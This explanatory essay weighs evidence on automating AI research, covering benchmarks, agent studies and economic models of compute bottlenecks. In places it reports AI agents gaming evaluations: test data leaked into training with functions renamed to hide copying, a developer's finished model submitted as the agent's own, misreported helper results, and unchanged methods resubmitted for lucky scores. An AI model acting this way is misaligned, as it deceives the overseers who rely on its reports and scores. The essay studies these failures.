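Automatic scoring helps AI systems both while they learn and while they work. During training, developers can let a model attempt a task thousands of times and reinforce whatever led to high scores, without anyone grading the attempts. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) applies this method to AI research. RSI-Dojo generates post-training tasks that a computer can run and score, and the agents' attempts at them are used to train better agents. Models can practise any part of AI research that someone can turn into such a task.

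An agent that can use a scorer while it works can succeed by trying many variants. Suppose that only one in twenty of its ideas for speeding up a program works. If it can time each version, 60 attempts give it a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If it couldn't time them and had to pick one of the 60 at random, its chance would be 5 per cent. How long each check takes also matters. An agent can time a kernel in seconds, but in the Athanor campaign agents had to train a model before they could score a recipe, and the four agents together requested only 255 full evaluations in more than four days.

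AI systems can also make progress on open-ended problems when there is a good way to score the results. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an unsolved problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

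### Where the scores mislead

An agent that can search for better solutions can also find ways to exploit the scorer. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit the PostTrainBench runs for cheating, and it flagged 12 of the 84 runs by Opus 4.6, usually because test questions had got into the training data. In one case the agent had renamed the functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. Flagged runs received only the base model's score, but the auditor could miss cheating or flag honest runs.

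Rank and colleagues suggest that stronger agents are better at finding such shortcuts, since Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most flags. The evidence is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags. Later researchers have taken more precautions. The Athanor agents could not see the second set of questions, and for *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou and colleagues attacked their own testing software and fixed the flaws they found, though this may not stop attacks they didn't think of.

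The tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, and the model's fix has to pass the project's tests. Clark calls it a "reliable proxy" for coding ability and cites a rise in scores from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent for Mythos Preview. The later figure comes from a different set of problems, SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI withdrew its support for this set in February 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

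That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the set. A programmer who had never seen the expected answers would probably lose points on many of them, so a score of 93.9 per cent may partly reflect memorised answers. Models have clearly become much better at programming since 2023, but the highest scores are poor evidence of how much better. Clark's advice to look at the overall trend doesn't fully solve the problem. Combining many tests helps when their flaws are unrelated, but these tests share the flaw of including only work a program can score.

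Anthropic's speedup exercise is also far smaller than a real training run. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup, because the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has. A company's main training code has far less. If it already reaches 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical maximum speed, a plausible figure, rewriting the same calculation can make it at most 2.5 times faster. Larger gains would require changing the calculation and then testing whether the resulting model is still as good. A run on thousands of chips also suffers hardware faults and communication delays that do not occur in a small task on ordinary processors.

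### The weak and middle claims

Agents can now do much of the work that Owen's interviewees described as most time-consuming, at least when someone has defined the task and supplied a way to check the result. These scores don't show how much of a laboratory's software work comes in that form, and participants in CSET's workshop considered existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring how far AI research has been automated. The scores also don't test the weak claim, which is about how researchers spend their hours, but they are relevant to what follows if it is true.

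Athanor gives the best support for the middle claim, that a good software engineer's skills suffice for nearly all of the work. Its agents matched a professional team's model through competent engineering and knowledge of published methods, without a major new idea. But people had already decided which six abilities mattered and how to measure them. Much of the public data the agents used also came from stronger models, whose answers the small model learned to imitate. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to imitate.

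## Choosing problems and judging results

In almost every test where AI systems have done well, people chose the goal and the scoring before the agents started. The main objection to the strong claim is that such choices are a large part of research. Someone has to decide what to test, when to give up on an idea and what a result shows. A researcher may carry out all these decisions in code, but that doesn't make them software engineering. For example, it is hard to know whether to stop a training run, even though stopping it takes only one short command.

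A researcher often doesn't know what the right answer looks like, and may even have to decide whether the question was worth asking. A defender of the strong claim could answer that engineers make the same kind of decisions, since a programmer who is debugging also forms hypotheses, tests them and drops the ones that fail. But she usually knows what the program should do, so she can tell when she has fixed it. An agent could therefore be excellent at debugging and poor at research, and only a task without a ready-made score would reveal the difference.

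### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two tasks of this kind. Each task was the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. Those researchers wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and later graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

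Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. The agent had six days (five plus a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on the model, credit for renting chips, and full web access. It could start helper agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that developers can adjust by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a model's accuracy has dropped on new data, before anyone has the right answers for that data. On the conference's scale of 1 to 6, the agent's personality paper scored 2 (reject) and its alarm paper scored 1 (strong reject).

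The agents did all the engineering, apart from one bug in the harness that Kirgis and colleagues had to patch. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the mistake each time.

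The agents' problems began when they tested their hypotheses. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, because the first of its three methods had given some good results. It picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "formal", trained models on text typical of each trait, and measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, objected that this measure might be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words even if nothing else about its personality has changed, and an experiment can have this problem even if its code is flawless.

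The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never looked for a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It argued that the alarm it had been asked for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, knew from his own research that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but he called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also relied heavily on data it had artificially altered. The simpler alarm it proposed, which ignores the model's inner workings, scored 0.76 on the artificial data but only 0.60 on real data, where guessing would score 0.5.

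The agents' AI reviewer rejected the drafts in all fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but didn't redesign the research. Both agents ignored the page limit and left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a dataset in which the change was real, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

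Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were far from neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they were coauthors of the study. In a side comment, Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which is the kind of bias to worry about. But the main criticisms, such as the hand-picked traits and the sweeping negative conclusion, don't depend on the graders' own answers, and the AI reviewer made them too.

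The agents had six days for questions that had taken the authors months. More time would probably not have helped much, since both agents running Opus 4.8 settled on a direction early and left money unspent. The task also required a paper, so an agent could not simply report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Stronger models have come out since the study.

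Some of the failures, such as exceeding the page limit and not watching the budget, don't concern research judgement. Any competent engineer would have avoided both, and better training may well fix them. The agents' readiness to accept weak experiments is more relevant. It counts directly against the strong claim, at least for these models, because they did the engineering and the research still failed.

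It is less clear how much this matters for AI progress. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that improving measurable scores will be enough for explosive progress, but concede that open-ended research of this kind may be unnecessary. If Clark is right that AI advances mostly through routine fixes, a company may need few projects like these two.

### The same model with a score to improve

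Opus 4.8 did much better in a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents had to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The score combined three to five tests of the behaviour, and a method scored zero unless it improved every one. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were excluded. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had not seen, and the methods still worked on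 models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers supplied about four ideas per behaviour and couldn't revise them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and learned from the scores. The agents' best score was also partly luck, because it was the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

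Chen and colleagues also tested judgement more directly, by comparing 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so human advice on where to start made no measurable difference.

But before any agent started, Chen and colleagues had chosen the ten behaviours, the tests for each and the formula that combined them. They had also banned shortcuts such as copying answers from a stronger model. When they gave agents only one test to improve on, the resulting methods didn't generalise, so the research succeeded partly because of the choice of tests. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues see their results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build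 the tests, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on this kind of audit, so 65 per cent may overstate how well the model behaved.

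Kirgis's team and Chen's team both used Opus 4.8, so the gap between their results probably comes from the tasks and the harnesses. Chen's agents found out within about an hour whether an idea had worked, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as an answer.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern does well-defined tasks under human direction, and people still supply the research judgement, so OpenAI's claim is compatible with the failures Kirgis and colleagues found.

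Even on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers do hand over, agents often need help. OpenAI had an AI system judge which of its researchers' requests had succeeded and estimate how long each would have taken a person. More than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't measure how much help people gave, since a brief correction and a complete change of plan might each count as one intervention. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed much of the open-ended work.

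Other companies seem to keep the same decisions for people. METR assessed agents inside four leading AI companies and saw no sign that any company let agents decide its research agenda or budget (cited in Kanke, 2026, *rTaste*). This is weaker evidence about what the agents could do, because the companies may just be cautious.

### Trying everything

Agents may not need good judgement, because they can try a hundred ideas in the time a person takes to choose one. Chen's agents did roughly this, and whether this approach works elsewhere depends mainly on the resources each trial takes.

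Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of an agent's ideas work, while a researcher with good judgement picks ideas that work 10 per cent of the time. On average, the agent needs 50 trials to find one success and the researcher needs 10. If a trial costs $5, good judgement saves $200 per success, which is less than Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers for an hour and a half of work. If a trial costs $1 million, it saves $40 million. Better judgement is therefore worth paying much for only when trials are expensive, even though the agent chooses equally badly in both cases.

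The relevant measure is how much time and compute it takes to run a trial good enough to settle the question. Kirgis's agents ran many experiments that needed little of either and abandoned ideas based on the results, but the experiments were too small or too artificial to show whether the ideas were bad. Chen and colleagues expect their method to slow down on harder problems for a similar reason, since some kinds of bad behaviour may appear only when an agent works for days, and each trial would then take days too.

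Large numbers of trials also produce false successes. If a useless method has a 1 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of 150 useless methods passes is 78 per cent. A second test can remove most of these, as long as it also takes few resources to run.

The ideas that agents try also have to include good ones. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four AI research areas up to the end of 2025. They had the models write more than 90,000 research proposals and compared these with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered the ideas in those papers only about 18 per cent as well as the papers covered one another's. Coverage levelled off well below the human level even in collections of proposals up to 17 times larger, so producing more ideas from the same models was not enough.

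Published papers are an imperfect standard, because an unpublished idea could be brilliant. But when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, they gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper. The models included light ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and stronger ones might do better. Chen's agents didn't need much variety. In their work on models' habit of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one known approach, which was good enough to build on.

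### One researcher with many agents

Ball answered the objection by arguing that one brilliant researcher could direct many automated juniors. The juniors would need little judgement of their own, because the researcher would supply it.

The number of agents a researcher can direct depends on how much attention each one needs. If an agent works for eight hours on a task and she spends half an hour specifying it and checking the result, she can keep 16 agents busy. If she spends four hours on each task, she can keep only two busy. OpenAI reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. This average includes people who use agents very little, and an hour of agent work may achieve much more or much less than an hour of human work.

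Agents are easy to direct when trials are cheap and decisive. Chen's scoreboard ranked the methods automatically, so a researcher could ignore most of them and study the best few. If a trial is expensive, she has to check the reasoning before running it, and if the result is inconclusive, she has to check the work afterwards. Experts on the two NeurIPS questions needed days to review what agents had produced in six days. At that rate, one researcher could direct only a few agents and would have little time for anything else.

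Checking may also miss errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a scenario in which automated research on AI safety looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone, because the tasks are hard to supervise. Adding agents would then produce more work with the same errors.

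AI reviewers could take over some of the checking. In Kirgis's study, they found many of the flaws that the human reviewers considered most damaging, but listed them among a lot of minor complaints. The agents gave the serious flaws and the minor complaints similar weight. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Training judgement

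Research judgement might also be a skill that models can learn, and at least the part that involves comparing ideas is trainable. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a model reads descriptions of two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Researchers can check the prediction by carrying out both ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for such comparisons beat the leading general models at them, and that some of the skill carried over to other fields.

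The leading models have some of it already. Kanke gave six of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted their outcomes and ranked the experiments by how much they were worth pursuing. Separate agents then attempted all the experiments, with a limit of 45 minutes on one chip, and three AI auditors judged the results.

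The models' first choices did better than random picks at matching the experiment that the auditors valued most. But Kanke could not show that these choices were better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first. The study covered only seven papers, so it could have missed a modest advantage. The auditors were also AI systems, and two were among the six models tested, so their idea of a valuable experiment may differ from an experienced researcher's.

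Training judgement requires examples with known outcomes, so the cost of a trial matters here too. Testing 10,000 ideas costs $50,000 at $5 each and $10 billion at $1 million each. A company can therefore train judgement most easily for cheap experiments, where it could also just try every idea. Published papers provide many outcomes for free, but they rarely report failed ideas, and few describe decisions about the largest training runs.

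*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations to avoid running trials. A model learns to predict which of two papers will be cited more, and its predictions are used as the score for training another model to propose ideas. Citations provide many examples, but they also reflect fashion, and a company choosing what to put into its next model needs to know what will work.

People have the same problem, since nobody has seen thousands of $200 million training runs. Experienced researchers learn mostly from smaller experiments and from the few large runs they have watched. A model could study the records of every run its company has made, which is more than any employee has seen. Whether this would be enough depends on how well lessons from small experiments carry over to large ones. Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast whether a method will work before anyone runs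 it and finding out which quick measurements predict the results of long runs, but they have not tested either idea.

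## How much faster research goes when its software work is automated

If AI systems took over all the software work at an AI company tomorrow, while people still chose the experiments and the company got no new chips, research would speed up. The size of this one-time gain depends on how much other work remains for people, and on whether the company has enough chips and data to use all the extra code. Whether research would then keep accelerating depends on the returns to research.

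### The work left over

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. The same arithmetic applies to people's working time. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole job as

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In a 100-hour project with 60 hours of software work, an AI system that does that work ten times as fast as a person cuts the 60 hours to 6. The project then takes 46 hours, a speed-up of 2.2 times. If software work takes 95 of the 100 hours, the project takes 14.5 hours, a speed-up of 6.9 times. Even if the software work took no time, the other work would still take 40 hours in the first project and 5 in the second, so the speed-ups can't exceed 2.5 and 20 times.

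The two projects roughly match two of the claims about AI research. If the weak claim is true and software takes 60 per cent of working hours, perfect coding systems make researchers at most 2.5 times as fast. If the middle claim is true and a software engineer's skills cover 95 per cent of the work, the limit is 20 times as fast. In the first case, once coding systems are ten times as fast as people, making them faster adds little, and most further gains have to come from giving AI other kinds of work.

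The same rule applies to machine time. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, found a faster kernel for training the Gemini models. The kernel cut training time by only 1 per cent (cited in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*), though that is still worthwhile on a very expensive run. A faster kernel speeds up only the part of the run that uses it. If that part took a hypothetical 5 per cent of the time, making it a quarter faster would save 1 per cent of the run, and no kernel could save more than 5 per cent.

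The same limit applies when AI improves some parts of a training system and not others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the result as a "growth spurt". AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, for example in making finished models run faster, and less with the basic design of models. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Further improvements to that process can at most double total efficiency from its original level, unless the other process improves too.

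Amdahl's law may underestimate the speed-up, because researchers would change the mix of their work. If coding took a tenth of the time, they might write three versions of a method and compare them instead of spending a week deciding which to write. A common formula that assumes researchers can easily shift their work in this way gives a speed-up of *s*^*p*, which is 4.0 instead of 2.2 for the first project and has no upper limit as *s* grows. But the law may also overestimate the speed-up, because agents create extra work for researchers. If the researcher on that project spends ten extra hours checking the agents' code, her speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.8.

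### More code and few more releases

Ordinary software development gives some evidence of how much human work remains. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

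Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made only 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases at later stages to the need for people to review the code and decide what to release. They also found a moderate rise in the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

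The study is observational, and people may adopt a new tool just when they are about to write a lot of code. Demirer and colleagues guarded against this by matching developers on their earlier activity and by running the same analysis on tools without AI. A harder problem is that lines of code measure work poorly, particularly if agents write longer programs than people would. The drop from commits to releases is more informative. But an AI company is not trying to produce releases on GitHub. It can reorganise its research around the new tools, and has a stronger reason to do so than most of these developers had.

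Demirer and colleagues summarise the pattern with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and what people do next. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, so at 0.25 much more code is little use without more people to deal with it. Economists use the same measure for compute, the other scarce input in AI research.

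### What chips allow

A researcher who spends an hour choosing an experiment and nine working days coding it could, with instant code, choose and code about 73 experiments in the same time. Running them all would take 73 times as many chips as running one, or 73 times as long on the chips she has.

The usual way to model this is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = [*a*·*C*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)·*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

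*Y* is the pace of software progress, *C* is research compute and *L* is labour, including the work of AI systems, all measured relative to today. The weight *a* is the importance of compute, and *ρ* sets how easily labour can replace compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*).

If *ρ* is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace approaches a ceiling of *a*^(1/*ρ*)·*C*. With *a* at one half and *ρ* at −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 times today's pace. If *ρ* is positive, the labour term and the pace both grow without limit as labour increases. If *ρ* is exactly zero, the formula becomes *C*^*a*·*L*^(1−*a*), which has no ceiling, though each further increase in pace takes a larger increase in labour.

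The table shows the pace for several elasticities, with chips fixed and equal weights on labour and compute.

| Elasticity | *ρ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

Across the elasticities in the table, ten times the labour multiplies the pace of research by 1.8 to 4.3. People who disagree about compute within that range of elasticities could still roughly agree about the next few years of coding assistants. With a thousand times the labour, which companies might approach if they could run huge numbers of automated researchers, their estimates would range from doubling the pace to multiplying it by 266.

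Ryan Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 times compute^0.45, is one version of the case where the elasticity is 1. Ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the progress, and a thousand times gives 45. Applying the formula to the speed-ups from Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much research would speed up under each claim when chips are fixed. If software is 60 per cent of the work and AI does it ten times as fast, progress speeds up 1.5 times, and doing it instantly would raise that only to 1.7. If software is 95 per cent of the work, the speed-ups are 2.9 and 5.2 times.

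Automated engineers also run on chips. If a company moved a fifth of its research compute from experiments to running agents, having less compute for experiments would slow its research by about 10 per cent, according to Greenblatt's formula. That loss would be small compared with the gain from ten times the labour, but agents that added little would not make up for it.

### Two estimates from one set of data

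Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company can easily replace people with compute, it should respond to that change by using much more compute per employee. If compute gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages and compute per employee rises by 2 per cent, the elasticity is 2.

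Using the raw amount of compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. But raw compute may be the wrong measure, because as models grow, a company needs larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. In their second model, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

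The estimates differ because the first uses the price of computation, which fell, and the second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages. In both models, companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests they were substituting it for labour, but if experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests labour couldn't replace them. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour would make research 4.6 times as fast under the first estimate and no faster under the second.

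The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the staff counts include people who work on products and operations. The figures for research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 per cent of research and development compute going to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs.

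If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, it should affect the estimates little, but an error that changes over time could distort them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second model is more vulnerable to this. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can always run the same number of frontier-sized experiments, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. The near-zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that chips will stop an acceleration, although there is still good reason to count large experiments.

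### Whether labour can make experiments go further

Sceptics of a software-driven explosion often use an elasticity estimated elsewhere in the economy. A study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7, which gives the ceiling of 5.7. Tom Davidson argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that such figures are a poor guide to AI research. Most cover short periods, before firms can reorganise, and in many of the studies the ratio of labour to capital only about doubles. A company that automated its researchers would change the ratio by several factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers to a factory, whereas AI systems could think faster than today's researchers and, in time, better.

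Davidson also replies that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability, so the supply of experiments grows during a software acceleration even if the supply of chips does not. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and their number stays fixed because better algorithms also make the largest models effectively larger. Davidson responds that, by this argument, progress should have slowed over the previous ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress didn't slow down.

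That reply is weaker for a single company. A company that increased its spending fast enough could have kept running as many large experiments as before while the world total fell. Researchers might also have learned more from each experiment, which would support Davidson's view.

Davidson also thinks the low ceilings are implausible. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models, so he finds it hard to believe that they would speed up progress less than tenfold. He admits that a sceptic could accept a ceiling that low. His best guess for *ρ* is between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute hardly matters early on but may matter a great deal later.

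In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same total compute as today's laboratories but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less algorithmic progress should also expect a company with a great many fast automated researchers to make far more. It would be odd if extra labour stopped being useful at exactly the amount companies have now.

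The comparison is a persuasive reply to the view that labour hardly matters. But real companies choose how many people to employ, and they may have hired until they were close to the point where more labour adds much less. Their researchers regularly want more chips than they get, whereas the slow company would have more chips than its staff could keep busy.

### Why companies did not hire more engineers

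Some sceptics go further and argue that cheap automated engineers would add little. AI companies have enormous amounts of money and the world has many competent programmers, they say, so if a shortage of coding were holding research back, the companies would already have hired enough engineers to end it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025, and that the number of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. The companies seem to be expanding both as fast as they can, though the staff figures include people outside research.

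The argument also wrongly equates what engineers are worth at their present price with what they would be worth if they were nearly free. A company stops hiring when one more engineer on $500,000 a year would add less than $500,000 of value. If an equally good agent cost $5,000, the company would want many more of them, for work that isn't worth an engineer's salary today. For example, agents could check every small experiment for bugs before it starts and monitor it all night while it runs.

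Hiring more engineers also can't speed up research the way faster agents could. Thirty engineers who would each take a month to write a program can't write it together in a day, and each new employee needs training and supervision. Agents that work thirty times as fast as a person would shorten the wait between one experiment and the next. The hiring argument is good evidence that coding hours are not the only thing holding research back, but we can't infer much from it about what would happen if engineering became a hundred times cheaper and thirty times faster.

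### Improvements that need a large training run

Davidson's case depends partly on learning from small experiments, but some of the most important improvements in AI's history may have been nearly invisible in them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, one of the word-by-word designs it replaced. In a training run of 10^15 calculations, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM for the same result. In a run 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. If this trend held up to 10^23 calculations, roughly the size of the largest runs in the data used, the advantage of modern methods would exceed 20,000 times.

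The paper attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind: the switch to transformers and "Chinchilla" training, which uses smaller models and more data for the same amount of compute. The other changes the researchers tested added little. This counts against the view that AI advances through a steady supply of small engineering gains. The apparent yearly gains may have come largely from using two old ideas in ever larger training runs.

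If AI progress came mostly from larger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not make its runs larger and would lose that source of progress, however much of its engineering it automated. This limit comes from training compute, so it would remain even if automated researchers needed hardly any experiments. Most estimates of what research effort achieves leave out training compute, and so credit researchers with gains that came from larger runs.

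Epoch AI considers this evidence suggestive but shaky. The experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, or below 10^17 for the LSTM, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating across more than five orders of magnitude. In its newsletter, Epoch also offers a competing explanation, that much of the gain came from better data. Companies have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic data aimed at the skills they want. Models also improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger training runs.

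If data is the main source of progress, automated engineers might achieve a lot without more chips, for example by building better training environments. The newsletter's author still thinks a software-driven explosion is less likely than he did before examining the evidence. He puts the chance that software improves efficiency 100,000-fold within a year at about 15 per cent. Davidson, who disagrees with him about compute, gives 10 to 40 per cent for roughly the same event without new hardware. Since the first estimate falls within Davidson's range, the two disagree much less than their arguments about compute suggest.

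### Data that takes time to collect

Better data helps only if someone can produce it quickly. Models can generate and check much of their own training data for mathematics and code, but data for other skills has to come from people with those skills. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI developers. One of its projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and few experts can design the tasks. He warns that anyone who tries to expand this work too quickly will "just produce slop".

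Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues more broadly that much of what researchers know is not written down. Running a large cluster or coordinating dozens of research projects takes experience, and some of the studies a model would need to learn from haven't happened yet. He imagines every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work to an AI system. Even then, he expects that collecting the recordings would take months, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add several years to the whole process.

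Davidson told Transformer that he expects the problem to have a general solution. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more practice, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible. An AI system that found one might need only a small sample of data from each new field. But finding one is a research problem, perhaps the kind Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at.

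The limit is weaker for AI research than for most other work. An AI company produces data about AI experiments whenever it runs them, and its experts work in the same building. It can't produce data about chip factories or hospitals that way. The company might therefore speed up its own research considerably while its models improve much more slowly at running a chip factory.

### Why *AI 2027* gives coding 5 times and research 25

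In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in April 2025, automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year, but even this scenario distinguishes automated engineering from automated research. In its supporting analysis, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe a "superhuman coder" that works 30 times as fast as a company's best programmer. With 5 per cent of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. Coding then goes about 100 times as fast, but they estimate that software progress goes only about 5 times as fast, because people still choose the experiments and interpret the results, and everyone has to wait for runs to finish.

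They reach 5 by listing ways in which abundant coding could get more out of the same chips.

| Effect of abundant coding | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Moving chips quickly to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Replacing large experiments with smaller ones | 1.2 to 2 |
| Losing fewer runs to bugs, and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical agents | 0.8 to 1 |

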